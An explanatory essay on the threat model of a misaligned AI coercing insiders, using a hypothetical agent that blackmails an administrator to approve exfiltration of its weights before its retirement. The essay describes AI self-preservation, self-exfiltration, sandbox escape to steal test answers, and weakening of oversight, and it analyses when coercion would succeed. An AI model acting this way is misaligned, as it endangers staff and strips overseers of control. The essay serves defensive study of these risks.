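# Could a misaligned AI coerce insiders to obtain compute, model weights or access?

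## What does it mean for an AI to coerce an insider?

An AI system coerces an insider when it threatens a person who can provide something it cannot get by itself. This is a threat model, a description of a possible harm that helps defenders prepare for it. The AI in this threat model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and operators did not intend and would reject. An insider is someone whose job gives them authorized access to systems, data, facilities or decisions. This could be a cloud administrator or research director at an AI company, a technician at a rented data center, or an official who decides whether a model stays in service.

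An insider could hand over model weights, compute or access. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it. Compute is the processors and running time needed to train or run a model. Access is permission to reach a system or change something in it, such as an account, a key or an exemption from monitoring. Self-exfiltration is when an AI system causes a copy of its own weights to end up outside its developer's control.

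In a hypothetical case, an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) sorts internal support requests at an AI lab and can read much of the staff's mail to do so. There it finds a plan to retire it at the end of the month, and messages showing that an administrator hid a dismissal for misconduct when she applied for her job. The agent writes to her that a transfer of its weights to outside storage is awaiting her approval. If she doesn't approve it tonight, the agent will send the messages to the lab's personnel office.

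Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. When the threat is to reveal damaging information, as it is for the administrator, it is usually called blackmail. The demand is her approval, and the harm is the message to the personnel office, which follows only if she refuses. The agent implies that it will keep quiet if she approves. Her secret is the leverage, meaning whatever makes a threat effective. Leverage can also be a debt or a vulnerable relative, and it only works on someone who minds the threatened harm. An administrator who had already told her manager about the dismissal would have little to fear.

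Without that unstated promise, she would have no reason to comply. In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Schelling pointed out that a threat has to leave its target a choice, so it needs an assurance, such as "stop, and I won't shoot." He also thought that compellence, his term for threats meant to make someone act, is harder to manage than threats meant to stop someone from acting. It needs a deadline, and it leaves open how much will be enough. He remarked that ordinary blackmailers find their assurances troublesome. The agent has the same problem, because the administrator's approval tonight would not delete the old messages and would give the agent a second, much worse secret about her.

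*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of a book on coercion between states, treats this as a general obstacle. Targets hold out when they expect to be punished whatever they do, or when a concession would give the coercer new material to use against them. The chapter's example from computer crime is the WannaCry ransomware of May 2017, which hit 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 to unlock the files. The attackers gave victims little reason to think that paying would recover their files, and a week later about 300 had paid. Some of the others surely had backups, so doubt about recovery can't fully explain why so few paid, but it fits what victims told reporters at the time.

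### When a threat counts as coercion

Philosophers have tried to say exactly when one party coerces another, and many of them start from an essay that Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy boils his account down to six conditions. With the agent and the administrator in the two roles, they run as follows:

1. The agent aims to keep her from refusing.
2. It communicates a claim to her.
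3. The claim is that if she refuses, the agent will bring about something that makes refusing less attractive to her than approving.
4. She finds the claim credible.
5. She does not refuse.
6. Part of her reason is to make the threatened consequence less likely.

Philosophers disagree about whether coercion requires the target to give in. On Nozick's account, an administrator who responds to a threat by calling security has faced only attempted coercion, while Kiener, in *Coercion*, notes that other theorists count the technique itself as coercion, whatever the target does. The narrower usage is useful for security work, since it reserves "coerced insider" for someone who misuses their access because of a threat rather than greed, grievance or belief. A failed attempt still matters to defenders because it shows what the system will do.

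A harder question is whether the AI intends to coerce anyone. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what the management of human insiders can teach about AI, warn that what looks like calculated deceit by a language model may be no more than statistical prediction from an ambiguous prompt. The same could be true of a threat. They may well be right about the mechanism, but it makes little difference to the administrator who receives the message. It threatens a harm that the agent can cause, and she has to decide on that basis.

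Whether a threat would leave someone "worse off" also depends on the baseline. Nozick, as Kiener explains, distinguished what a person would normally expect from what morality requires. The administrator expects her secret to be kept, so by the first standard the agent's message is plainly a threat. The moral standard gives a less clear answer, since the lab may have every right to know about the dismissal and telling it might wrong nobody. Some philosophers answer that tying a legitimate act to an unrelated demand is itself illegitimate. Kiener's example is a person who threatens to report someone's crimes unless they enroll in a clinical trial. This seems the right way to distinguish the agent's options. If the agent simply reported the dismissal, it might be overstepping its job, but it would not be coercing anyone. Demanding an approval in exchange for its silence is coercion even if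 every word in the old messages is true.

An insider who is coerced may still be to blame for what they do. Kiener gives the example of someone who is threatened with broken windows unless they kill a person. The threat is real, but it does not excuse the killing. An administrator who let out a dangerous model to protect her career would be closer to that case than to a bank clerk held at gunpoint.

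### Why an AI would want resources

The invented case doesn't specify the agent's final goal, but this hardly matters for the threat model. Suppose one system is trying to prove theorems and another to raise a company's sales by any means. Both will make more progress with more processors, and both will fail if their operators switch them off or retrain them toward another goal. So a system that plans ahead has a reason to gain resources and stay in operation almost whatever its final goal is, much as people with very different ambitions all find money useful. AI theorists call this instrumental convergence. The argument applies only to systems that pursue a goal over time and take account of what happens to themselves. It shows that such systems have a reason to act this way, but not that they will, since a system may have learned to accept shutdown or may judge that grabbing resources would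 only get it caught. Whether present models act on such reasons is an empirical question, which researchers have probed with the blackmail test, a simulated office scenario in which a model learns that it will be replaced and finds compromising facts about the person responsible.

### Arguments, lies, bribes and pleas

An AI system can also influence an insider through persuasion, which changes what the person believes, whereas coercion changes what they stand to lose. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), written for the research organization FAR.AI, draws this distinction and leaves blackmail out of its study as a grey area. The distinction matters for defense because persuasion can be countered with better arguments. If the agent had argued that releasing its weights would be good for science, a colleague could have talked the administrator out of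 it. Once she is under threat, the colleague has no mistaken belief to correct, because she knows exactly what the files are.

Warnings are a borderline case between coercion and persuasion. Suppose the agent tells her that if the lab retires it, a human team will take over the mailbox and probably find the old messages. If that is true and the agent has no hand in it, the agent has told her a fact that happens to suit its purposes. If the agent itself decides whether anyone sees the messages, it is threatening her, even if it phrases the threat as a warning. Only the second case meets Nozick's third condition, that the speaker will bring about the consequence.

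Deception gets the person to believe something false, as when the agent labels the transfer a routine backup and she approves it. A bluff combines deception with coercion. An agent that falsely claims to hold damaging messages deceives her about its leverage, then uses that false belief to coerce her. Nozick requires only that she find the threat credible, so a bluff that works is still coercion.

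Bribery makes the person better off if they comply and leaves their situation unchanged if they refuse. A single message can combine a bribe with a threat, for example by promising payment for approval and threatening to tell the personnel office everything if the person refuses. Philosophers call this a throffer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies it as a threat because the outcome the target likes less would leave them worse off than they would normally be. Kiener cites the philosopher Zimmerman's argument that even a pure offer can coerce if whoever makes it also blocks the alternatives, as when an employer offers someone badly paid work while keeping them from finding a job elsewhere.

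A sympathetic appeal asks for help out of pity or fondness. A model that an administrator talks to every day might plead with her to stop its retirement, and she might give in without being threatened. What people commonly call emotional blackmail is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes someone who makes it clear that they will sulk and withdraw their friendship unless they get their way. This has the form of a threat, but the entry lists it as manipulation, alongside guilt trips and nagging. Most AI versions probably belong there too, since a person can usually walk away from a cold chatbot without losing much. For someone who relies heavily on the system's company, the loss would be real, and coercion would be the better word. No agreed theory settles such cases. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, places manipulation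 between rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and says that philosophy still lacks a broad account of it.

### Two meanings of AI insider risk

Security writers use "AI insider risk" to mean two different things. One is that the AI system is itself the insider. Martin and Mercer define a human insider as a person whom an organization trusts and who breaks that trust through conduct that could do harm, and they observe that the definition fits AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that a model with authorized access and the ability to act against its organization's wishes poses the same kind of risk as a member of staff. They develop this argument at length for the US government, where models now run on classified military networks and an AI platform called GenAI.mil has passed 1.3 million users.

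At other times the phrase means that the AI acts through a human insider, who has access that the AI lacks. Coercing insiders is a risk of this kind, and blackmail shows how much the two meanings differ. Pistillo and colleagues list blackmail among the misaligned behaviors that researchers have observed in test settings, and they classify the possible damage as a leak, an unauthorized disclosure of information. But when the administrator gives in, the damage is the loss of the weights, and her secret stays private for the moment. Still, an AI's own insider access often makes it possible to coerce a human insider. The invented agent could threaten the administrator only because the lab had given it access to staff mail.

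Definitions of the human insider vary as well, and the choice of definition affects whom defenders watch. Martin and Mercer recount that the British government's authority for personnel security (the vetting, support, supervision and monitoring by which an organization reduces insider risk) used to apply the word only to people who exploit their access for unauthorized purposes, or intend to. In 2023 it widened the term to anyone who has, or previously had, authorized access or knowledge. *Insider Threat Mitigation*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), similarly defines an insider as any person who has or had such access or knowledge. Martin and Mercer complain that the new British wording turns literally everyone into an insider. That breadth is an advantage when dealing with coercion, because the administrator had no plan to misuse anything until the message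 arrived, and a search for employees with bad intentions would have missed her.

CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". A coerced insider acts wittingly but unwillingly, which that phrase does not quite capture. CISA revised its main insider threat guide in September 2026. According to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the new material on AI covers AI used to manipulate or deceive employees, but not AI systems that are themselves insiders. A misaligned system that threatens staff for its own purposes falls somewhere between the two. The guide does cover AI that targets employees, but the techniques SecureWorld mentions, phishing and deepfakes, are ones human attackers already use.

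### What "before superintelligence" assumes

The threat model assumes a system weaker than a superintelligence, which is usually defined as a system that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly everything. The assumed system can read through a large mailbox, work out what a fact would mean to someone, and write a convincing message. But people can still catch it, because its actions leave records that others can check, and they can stop it by withdrawing its permissions or switching it off. The person it threatens can also refuse.

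Coercion is risky for the AI. The person it threatens may take the threat to security as evidence, and if operators shut the system down, it may be unable to carry out the threat or keep its promise. A system that could take its own weights unaided would gain nothing by involving a witness. The danger therefore lies mainly in the period when AI can make a credible threat but still needs an insider's help. Nobody knows how long that period will last. It probably won't have a clear beginning or end, since a system may be very good at reading people's mail but unable to approve a file transfer.

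## Why would an AI need a person, and what could that person give it?

Early writers on AI risk thought an AI would need a person to get out because they imagined it as an "Oracle", a powerful AI confined to one computer and able only to answer questions. Whoever read its answers was its only channel to the world. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) lists blackmail and bribery among the ways an Oracle might get its controllers to release it, and cites a 2012 paper by Armstrong and colleagues. A footnote mentions informal games in which one person played the Oracle and another its supervisor, and the Oracle's player won surprisingly often. These games were between people, so they are weak evidence of what an AI could get from someone whose job was at risk.

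By 2022, writers were treating people less as gatekeepers and more as a resource. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists things that could help a misaligned system gain power, including compute, money, secrecy and human labor. The system might get that labor by paying people, making them promises, persuading them, or coercing them with physical threats or blackmail. Carlsmith wrote the list partly to show that trying to gain power is a long way from gaining it, because such a system would face many obstacles.

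In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky imagined AI systems no cleverer than people that recruit human allies by deception, by threats such as blackmail, or by honest promises of good treatment later. The allies rent servers and buy property in their own names, giving the systems places to run that the authorities would struggle to identify. He added that threats might also win over political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AI systems. He calls the scenario speculative, and it involves a huge population of AIs working together rather than a single agent with access to a mailbox.

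A later scenario comes closest to the invented case of the agent and the administrator. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) describe a system that works inside an AI company and finds compromising information about an employee. They write that the system could use this information to make the employee argue for it in internal decisions, raise its privileges or copy its weights out of the company. They expected manipulation of this general kind to succeed within a few years against companies without specific defenses, but said that the models of mid-2025 had not yet shown they could carry out sophisticated manipulation in the real world.

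For Carlsmith and Karnofsky blackmail is one item in a list, and neither compares it with the other items. An argument that an AI has good reason to coerce an insider needs four premises:

1. The AI wants something that lies behind a barrier.
2. It can't get past the barrier with software alone.
3. Some insider can.
4. Threatening that insider costs the AI less than other ways of getting them to act.

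A system might still threaten someone when one of these premises is false, because models make bad choices too. But defenders who know which one is false in their own organization know which kind of attack to expect instead.

### What an AI would gain by breaking out

Instrumental convergence gives almost any goal-directed system a reason to want resources, but not necessarily a reason to leave the place that has them. An AI that works inside a lab already runs on some of the best hardware in the world, and its share may be growing. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that the proportion of its computing power used to write internal AI code had risen a hundredfold within six months, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. In Karnofsky's most likely starting scenario, hostile systems mostly behave well while people run more of them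 and give them more to do. A patient misaligned AI might do the same without threatening anyone.

Jan Leike's *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023), written while he worked at OpenAI, describes even worse prospects for a model outside the lab. He thought an escaped model would most likely fall behind newer ones, because improving itself would take a great many processors and world-class research skills. It might find a niche, possibly a criminal one, that earned enough to pay its cloud bills. Criminals could also steal the model, since it might not be good at its own security.

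So escape is not worth the risk for a system that expects to stay in service. It becomes attractive when the system will be taken out of service anyway, as with the hypothetical agent due to be retired at the end of the month.

An AI can benefit from weaker oversight without giving up the lab's hardware. A system that plans far ahead and isn't facing a deadline would probably want this most from an insider.

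### Hacking instead of coercion

The main objection to this threat model is that an AI good enough at hacking wouldn't need anyone. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarized in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8*, names both hacking and social manipulation as abilities that would help an AI escape human control. Leike gives three ways for a model to get its weights out: persuading an employee, tricking one, and exploiting flaws in the lab's systems. A model that can exploit those flaws has no reason to involve an employee, who might report it.

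In July 2026, OpenAI's agents showed how much access an AI can get by hacking. OpenAI was testing the cyber capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both without their usual guardrails. Transformer reports that the models cheated by escaping an isolated test environment and stealing the test answers from a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The day before announcing this, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had hacked its way onto the internet and posted its benchmark results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, despite an instruction to keep them private. Neither account mentions the models threatening, bribing or deceiving anyone to get access.

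Still, the incident is weaker evidence about weight theft than it might seem. The agents were taking a hacking test, so their hacking is unsurprising. Judging by what they broke into, they were after the answers, and wanting a good score is very different from wanting to escape. A sandbox is the walled-off computer where an agent's tools run, while the weights are on the servers that run the model, often elsewhere, so leaving the sandbox doesn't necessarily bring an agent near its own weights. On the forum LessWrong, commenters under *But have the weights left the server* disagreed about how much protection this separation gives. One suggested that taking the weights would have produced many more signals than the break-in did, and another asked how a lab could keep weights apart from the machines that use them. The commenters were outsiders relying on public statements, so they couldn't settle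 the question, but their exchange does identify what a lab would have to get right.

An AI doesn't need a person's help if it can get what it wants by exploiting software flaws alone, and can find those flaws before anyone notices it trying. Carlsmith adds that the AI's hacking skill has to be judged against the defenses of its time, and that the defenders will also have AI to help them.

Defenders of the threat model reply that people are still a way in when technical barriers get harder. Dassanayake and colleagues start from the common claim in cybersecurity research that humans are the weakest link, and infer that a misaligned AI would target them. The argument is strongest where the barrier is physical or depends on a human decision. If a server has no network connection, even an AI that is very good at hacking needs someone to walk over to it. If a contract needs a signature, someone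 with the authority has to sign.

The reply is less convincing if the lab strengthens its approval process as well as its software. Under dual authorization, for example, the system requires two people to approve a sensitive action, so a single coerced insider is worth much less to the AI. The reply also fails if the software is so insecure that the AI doesn't need to coerce anyone. Karnofsky's impression in 2022 was that security holes are widespread and that reasonably competent people can find many of them. Coercion is therefore most useful against an organization that has spent heavily on technical security but still leaves some important approvals to one person.

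An AI could also combine the two methods, hacking most of the way in and using a person for the last step, so better hacking doesn't always reduce the danger to insiders. Over the longer run, automation probably does reduce that danger, though it may not make people safer overall. Carlsmith notes that automated infrastructure would be easier for an AI to control than infrastructure that needs human labor, and each step that a lab or data center automates is one fewer for which an AI could need a person's help.

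### What an insider adds

Martin and Mercer write that insiders can do more harm than outsiders because their organization trusts them and gives them legitimate access, they know how its security works, and they may have authority over other people. Martin and Mercer consider the most dangerous insiders to be those recruited and directed by a capable outside actor, such as a foreign intelligence service or an organized crime group.

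Unlike a typical recruiter of insiders, a misaligned AI may already be inside the organization. An agent that reads the staff's mail has its own access and could have a great deal of information about the organization, but it lacks a staff member's authority. The invented agent could prepare every detail of the transfer to outside storage, but the transfer would still wait for the administrator because the lab requires a person to approve it.

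Some insider can nearly always get past a given barrier, because people built it and maintain it, but one insider may not be able to do it alone. Leike observed that the more employees have direct access to the weights, the easier it could be for a model to get them out. Wider access could also make coercion easier, because each additional person with access is one more who might have something to lose. If the weights can move only when several people agree, the AI has to coerce all of them, and any of them could report it.

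### Why a threat rather than a bribe or a lie

Threats have an economic advantage over bribes, because a blackmailer doesn't have to pay the target or carry out the threat if the target complies. An AI agent usually has no money of its own, but it may have plenty of information. If it has a damaging fact about someone, it can threaten them by sending a message.

An employee the AI has threatened may be afraid, but they have a better case to bring to security than one it has deceived, persuaded or bribed. They know exactly what is going on, have done nothing wrong at work yet, and have a strong reason to want the AI switched off. A deceived employee doesn't know there is anything to report, a persuaded one doesn't want to report it, and a bribed one would have to confess to a crime.

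A threat also needs leverage, which many people don't offer, but other approaches can work on people with nothing to hide. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) considers a message from space that contains an AI, which researchers keep on an isolated computer. The AI offers a cure for cancer and asks for a small favor in return, such as 10% more computing capacity. Then one night it talks to a guard whose daughter is dying of cancer. The guard has nothing to hide, and the request doesn't sound like a serious betrayal. The example assumes that the AI can cure cancer, or can convince a desperate parent that it can, and a system far short of superintelligence would have less to offer.

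Smaller offers might also work. Dassanayake and colleagues suppose that a small fraction of the ambitious people at leading AI companies might compromise security for an extreme personal reward. Others might help in good faith because the AI has convinced them that it has moral standing and deserves its freedom. Carlsmith expects AI systems to have an incentive to make such appeals whether or not the appeals are justified, and thinks that some would be.

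Threats are probably not the easiest means in general. For most requests a lie would be safer for the AI, because it can pass the request off as routine. A threat could plausibly be easier when the AI is short of time, already holds the damaging fact, and is making a request that the insider would recognize and refuse. Leike, who was considering how models might escape and not blackmail in particular, mentioned persuasion and trickery but not threats. Judging by effort and risk alone, an AI would resort to coercion only after easier approaches had failed. Finding out what models actually do in that position requires experiments.

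### Copying weights

Of the three things an AI might want from an insider, a copy of its weights is the hardest to take back. Leike defines a developer as having control of a model if it can take the model down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it. His rule of thumb for the near future is whether the model runs on the developer's own servers. Once a copy runs somewhere else, the developer can contact whoever administers the machines, but Leike warned that they might be unresponsive or uncooperative. He also thought an escape would likely be impossible to reverse, because copies and backups are easy to make and hard to track down. An insider who approved the transfer and later regretted it should report it, but she couldn't undo it.

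A copy of a model's weights does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable processors, and a large model needs many of them. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, takes up a terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. That would fill the memory of ten processors with 100 gigabytes each, and the model would need more memory to run. The processors also need fast connections to each other, electricity and software to run the model. Leike regarded the software as the easy part, since a capable model could install and debug code that others had stolen or published.

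The administrator's approval would let the invented agent move its weights to outside storage, but it would still need a person or an account to supply hardware to run them. It may have arranged that already. If not, defenders have some time to find the copy before it is run, though an outsider who found it first could run it for their own purposes.

### Gaining compute

An AI needs an insider least for compute, because compute is for sale. Carlsmith lists hacking, buying, renting and manufacturing as ways an AI could get it. Manufacturing is out of reach for almost everyone, since a modern chip factory costs billions of dollars, but renting a modest amount is an ordinary purchase. An AI with some money and a person willing to act as the customer wouldn't need to threaten anybody.

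Large amounts of computing power are harder to get, and they are in the data centers where the AI already runs. Karnofsky started from an estimate of what it would take to train the first AI with human-level abilities. On his assumptions, the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The exact figure depends on guesses about future technology, but if a model takes much more computing power to train than to run, the hardware that trained it can run many copies. Whoever controls the developer's data centers can therefore run the model on a far larger scale than someone running a stolen copy on ten rented processors. That gives an AI a reason to prefer a lab employee who can assign it more running time over a stranger who can rent processors.

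Compute also differs from weights because the AI needs it continuously, while weights only need to be copied once. To keep a model running, someone has to pay the bill or approve the allocation every month, while accountants and colleagues who want the same processors look at the records. A coerced insider therefore gets a new chance to report the threat each month, though each month also adds to what they would have to explain.

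### Weakening oversight

Weakening oversight can mean switching off monitoring, but it also includes much milder acts, such as exempting the AI from a check, postponing its retirement, toning down a worrying test result or speaking up for the AI in a meeting. Dassanayake and colleagues include such advocacy among the things a blackmailed employee could provide.

Here too, an AI may be able to do without a coerced employee. Transformer reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the company's internal code, and that labs increasingly use models to help build and monitor their successors. A misaligned model could fudge numbers or hide inconvenient results in experiments where nobody yet knows the right answer. Reuters, which Transformer cites, reported that a model inside OpenAI had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's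 internal constraints.

People matter more for formal decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, give it wider permissions or take it out of service. Labs reserve these decisions for people, so a model that writes code can influence them only through what it tells those people. A coerced decision can also be hard to spot. A manager who was pressured into keeping a doubtful model in service for another month looks much like one who made an honest mistake, while a large file on the wrong server is clearly a problem once somebody finds it. But a bad decision is usually easier to reverse than a leak, as long as the AI hasn't used the extra month to obtain something else.

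### Lab staff, cloud administrators and officials

Lab staff are the only group that could plausibly give an AI compute, model weights and access, but very few individual employees could provide all three. Someone who runs experiments may be able to use the weights but not export them, and someone who reviews safety tests may have no say over compute.

Cloud administrators maintain the machines that run other organizations' models. They could supply compute, and some might be able to reach stored weights, depending on how the lab has protected them. They could also help an escaped model by being slow to shut it down. Leike worried that the administrators of outside servers might not cooperate when a developer asked them to stop a model, and an administrator under threat would have a reason not to.

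Officials mostly control decisions and rarely control systems. A regulator can't copy weights that a private company holds, but could delay an order to withdraw a model or inspect the company less strictly. A procurement officer could recommend that an agency keep using the model. Some officials also run computer systems, now that governments use AI on their own networks, and they could give an AI the same kinds of help as the cloud administrators. The political leaders in Karnofsky's scenario and a company's chief executive are special cases because fewer people can overrule them.

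The table shows what a person with each broad type of authority could give an AI. The entries are inferences from how organizations usually divide such jobs, and any particular lab or agency may differ.

| Class of authority | What one person could deliver alone | What needs other people | How soon others would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab staff with access to weights | A copy, if the lab lets one person move the weights | Hardware to run the copy; the transfer itself, where the lab requires a second approval | Quickly if the lab monitors large transfers; otherwise perhaps only when the copy turns up |
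| Lab staff who assign compute | Some extra running time within their own allowance | A large or permanent allocation | Within days or weeks, as costs rise or other teams run short |
| Lab staff who oversee models | A skipped check, a softened report or a short delay | Deployment, retirement and lasting changes to monitoring | Often late, when someone reviews the decision |
| Cloud administrators | Modest running time, or a slow response to a request to stop a model | Large clusters; weights that the lab has encrypted and whose keys it keeps | Within a billing cycle for compute; sooner if a developer is pressing for a shutdown |
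| Officials | A delay, a favorable recommendation or, for some, a signature | Most contracts, rules and final decisions | Often late, because the result looks like ordinary judgment |

People outside these classes, such as volunteers who maintain open-source software that labs rely on, may also matter. But among the people in the table, one person rarely gives the AI everything it needs to escape. Someone who can copy the weights usually can't supply a data center, and a cloud administrator with idle processors usually doesn't have the weights. An AI that wants to leave therefore needs two helpers, or one helper and a way to hack or buy the rest. The employee who weakens oversight is the exception, because the AI is already running on the lab's hardware and can take advantage of a skipped check the same day.

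## When would a threatened person comply?

An insider's authority helps the AI only if the insider complies. In the invented case, if the administrator refuses, the agent may send the old messages to the personnel office. If she approves the transfer, the agent may send them anyway, and the lab may find out what she did.

Suppose she is purely self-interested and wants the option with the smaller expected loss. Her choice depends on six quantities:

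- *h*, the harm to her if her secret comes out
- *q*, the probability that it comes out if she refuses
- *r*, the probability that it comes out if she complies
- *d*, the chance that someone discovers she complied
- *L*, the penalty she faces in that case
- *m*, the moral and other costs of complying, such as a bad conscience

On average, refusing costs her *qh* and complying costs her *rh* + *dL* + *m*. She complies only if refusing costs more, which means that

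(*q* − *r*)*h* > *dL* + *m*

The left side is her gain from complying, which is the reduction in her chance of exposure multiplied by how much exposure would hurt her. The last of Nozick's conditions for coercion, as listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also requires that the target act partly to make the threatened consequence less likely. If *q* equals *r*, complying doesn't change her chance of exposure, so she gains nothing by it, however much exposure would hurt.

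In this example, *h* = 100, *q* = 0.6, *r* = 0.3, *d* = 0.2, *L* = 100 and *m* = 5. Complying spares her a loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30 but brings a loss of 0.2 × 100 + 5 = 25, so she complies. The table changes one value at a time. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Change | Complying saves | Complying costs | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 25 | Comply |
| Her employer tolerates the secret, so *h* falls to 60 | 18 | 25 | Refuse |
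| Better detection raises *d* to 0.5 | 30 | 55 | Refuse |
| Prompt shutdown of the AI cuts *q* to 0.4 | 10 | 25 | Refuse |

These measures look powerful partly because the starting values are close to the tipping point. Someone with a graver secret, say *h* = 300, would save 90 and lose 25 by complying, and no single measure would change her mind. If tolerance cut *h* in the same proportion, to 180, she would still save 54 and lose 25. Better detection would raise her loss to 55, still less than the 90 she would save. Prompt shutdown would reduce her saving to 30, still more than the 25 she would lose. Any two of the measures together would be enough to deter her, though tolerance and detection would only just do so, with 54 saved and 55 lost.

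Whether someone complies depends as much on the size of the request as on the size of the secret. Kiener's point that a threat to someone's windows doesn't excuse a killing suggests that *m* should be very large for releasing a dangerous model. It would be small for postponing a safety check by a week. If *d* = 0.05, *L* = 40 and *m* = 2 for the postponement, the total weight against complying is only 4, and a minor embarrassment with *h* = 20 is enough to make the person comply. An ordinary employee with an ordinary secret is therefore most vulnerable to requests for small favors that weaken oversight.

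Giving in also changes her next decision, because she now has the transfer to hide as well. With the starting values, the harm to her from exposure would now be 200, so complying with a further demand would leave her better off than refusing by 60 instead of 30. It is best for her to tell someone before she has done anything or, failing that, right after the first time.

Harsh penalties for complying with a threat are an old idea. Ginsburg and Shechtman's *Blackmail* describes an English statute of 1601 against raiders from Scotland that made it a capital crime to pay blackmail as well as to collect it. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, mentions a similar law against paying tribute to coastal pirates, which he didn't think was necessarily cruel. Pirates have less reason to threaten victims who dare not pay. But a severe penalty also gives anyone who has already complied a stronger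 reason to hide it, so a lab that relied on severity alone would hear about fewer cases.

### What the formula leaves out

The probabilities in the formula are the target's own estimates. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) modeled blackmail as a game in which the target resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. He concluded that logic alone can't settle whether a threat will succeed, because each side's estimates of the risks are subjective. A lab monitoring system that employees don't know about may therefore catch a coerced employee but won't deter one. An AI can also raise the target's estimate of *q* by lying about what it can do.

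Fear and shame can make people depart further from the formula. A frightened person may think only about being exposed tonight and ignore a prison sentence that might come next year. An ashamed person may not talk to the one colleague who could tell her that nobody will care about an old dismissal. Other people refuse out of anger or stubbornness, even when giving in would do them less harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the target's mood at the time may sometimes determine whether coercion works. Schelling used rational choice as a benchmark but warned that it might turn out to be a caricature of how people behave.

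Shame also depends heavily on how other people would react to the secret. Robbery in the old English common law normally required a threat of immediate violence. Ginsburg and Shechtman describe an exception that the courts made in the 1770s and 1780s for threats to accuse a man of sodomy. A later textbook defended the exception because such an accusation inflicted "a punishment more terrible than death". The same accusation gives a blackmailer little leverage where the law permits the conduct and neither family nor employer objects to it. An employer can reduce only the harm that it would cause itself, so a manager's tolerance won't help much if the administrator mainly fears that her husband will find out.

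"Refusal" in the formula covers both refusing quietly and reporting the threat. Only a report, or monitoring that catches the message, can lead to the prompt shutdown in the table. A protected way to report matters because reporting may mean telling the lab what the threatened person wants to hide from it, and for some people the lab finding out is most of *h*.

### Would the AI carry out the threat?

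If the administrator goes to security at once, the agent can no longer get her approval and would gain nothing by sending the old messages. Schelling saw this as a general weakness of threats. Once a threat has failed, the threatener has no reason to carry it out unless they committed to doing so earlier. A target who sees this may refuse because she expects the blackmailer not to carry out the threat. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, includes this problem in its definition of extortion, which requires that carrying out the threat leave the extorter worse off than holding back and worse off than never having threatened anyone.

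*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) models a threatener who can't commit to anything in advance. In the model, a threat can't extract any money if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. Blackmail does sometimes succeed, so real blackmailers must have ways around this, or their victims must reason differently from those in the model. Ellsberg described four ways a threatener can seem more credible: making an irrevocable commitment, putting up something to forfeit, leaving the target unsure what would be rational, and seeming irrational.

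The first difference between an AI and a human blackmailer is that the AI's operators can switch it off. A human blackmailer can still reveal the secret after the victim goes to the police, even from a cell. Shutting down an AI prevents it from revealing the secret only if its operators also stop any messages it has queued and any programs it has left behind. Otherwise, a message already scheduled to go out would commit the AI irrevocably to its threat. Even a complete shutdown doesn't reduce *q* to zero, because investigators will read the agent's logs, which contain the secret. The lab then decides how many people see it, and can tell the administrator so in advance.

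The prospect of shutdown can also make a threat more credible for a short time. A human blackmailer usually has something to lose by carrying out a threat, such as freedom or a chance of lenient treatment. An AI that expects its operators to delete it whatever it does has very little to lose, so the expected loss that makes the threat fail in Shavell and Spier's model largely disappears. But the AI also has nothing to gain, and theory doesn't predict what an indifferent system will do. Because the AI can act only until it is shut down, the speed of the shutdown matters a good deal.

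Shutdown does not help if a copy is already running elsewhere. In that case *q* stays at 0.6 after she reports, and in the example she complies. A copy of the weights alone would not include her secret, though. The agent learned about the dismissal by reading mail while it worked, so the outside copy would also need the working files and logs where that information is stored. The administrator cannot check whether an agent that claims to have such a copy is bluffing, but the lab's security staff may be able to, which is another reason for her to call them before she decides.

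The threat could work even though the AI risks deletion and the insider risks only her job. Slantchev (2014) argues in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes, that a credible threat need not hurt its target more than whoever carries it out. In Schelling's example, a driver threatens to smash an old car with a new one. The threat can work if the other driver believes it, even though the new car is worth more.

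It is harder to predict whether someone will believe a threat when it comes from a language model. The administrator can guess what a human blackmailer wants and fears, but she can't be sure that a model weighs consequences at all, and one that doesn't might carry out a threat even when it gains nothing by doing so. This resembles Ellsberg's tactic of seeming irrational, though perhaps nobody intended it. But the same unpredictability makes the AI's promise of silence less believable, because it might send the messages even after she complies. If *r* rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in the example, complying saves her only 10, which is less than the 25 she loses by complying.

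### Would it come back for more?

In Leppämäki's *Money Or Reputation* (2025), the central problem of blackmail is that the blackmailer can't commit not to demand more, however much the victim has already paid. Payment can still be rational in his model, which predicts how much the blackmailer can extract. That sum includes a premium that compensates the blackmailer for not taking the money and revealing the secret anyway.

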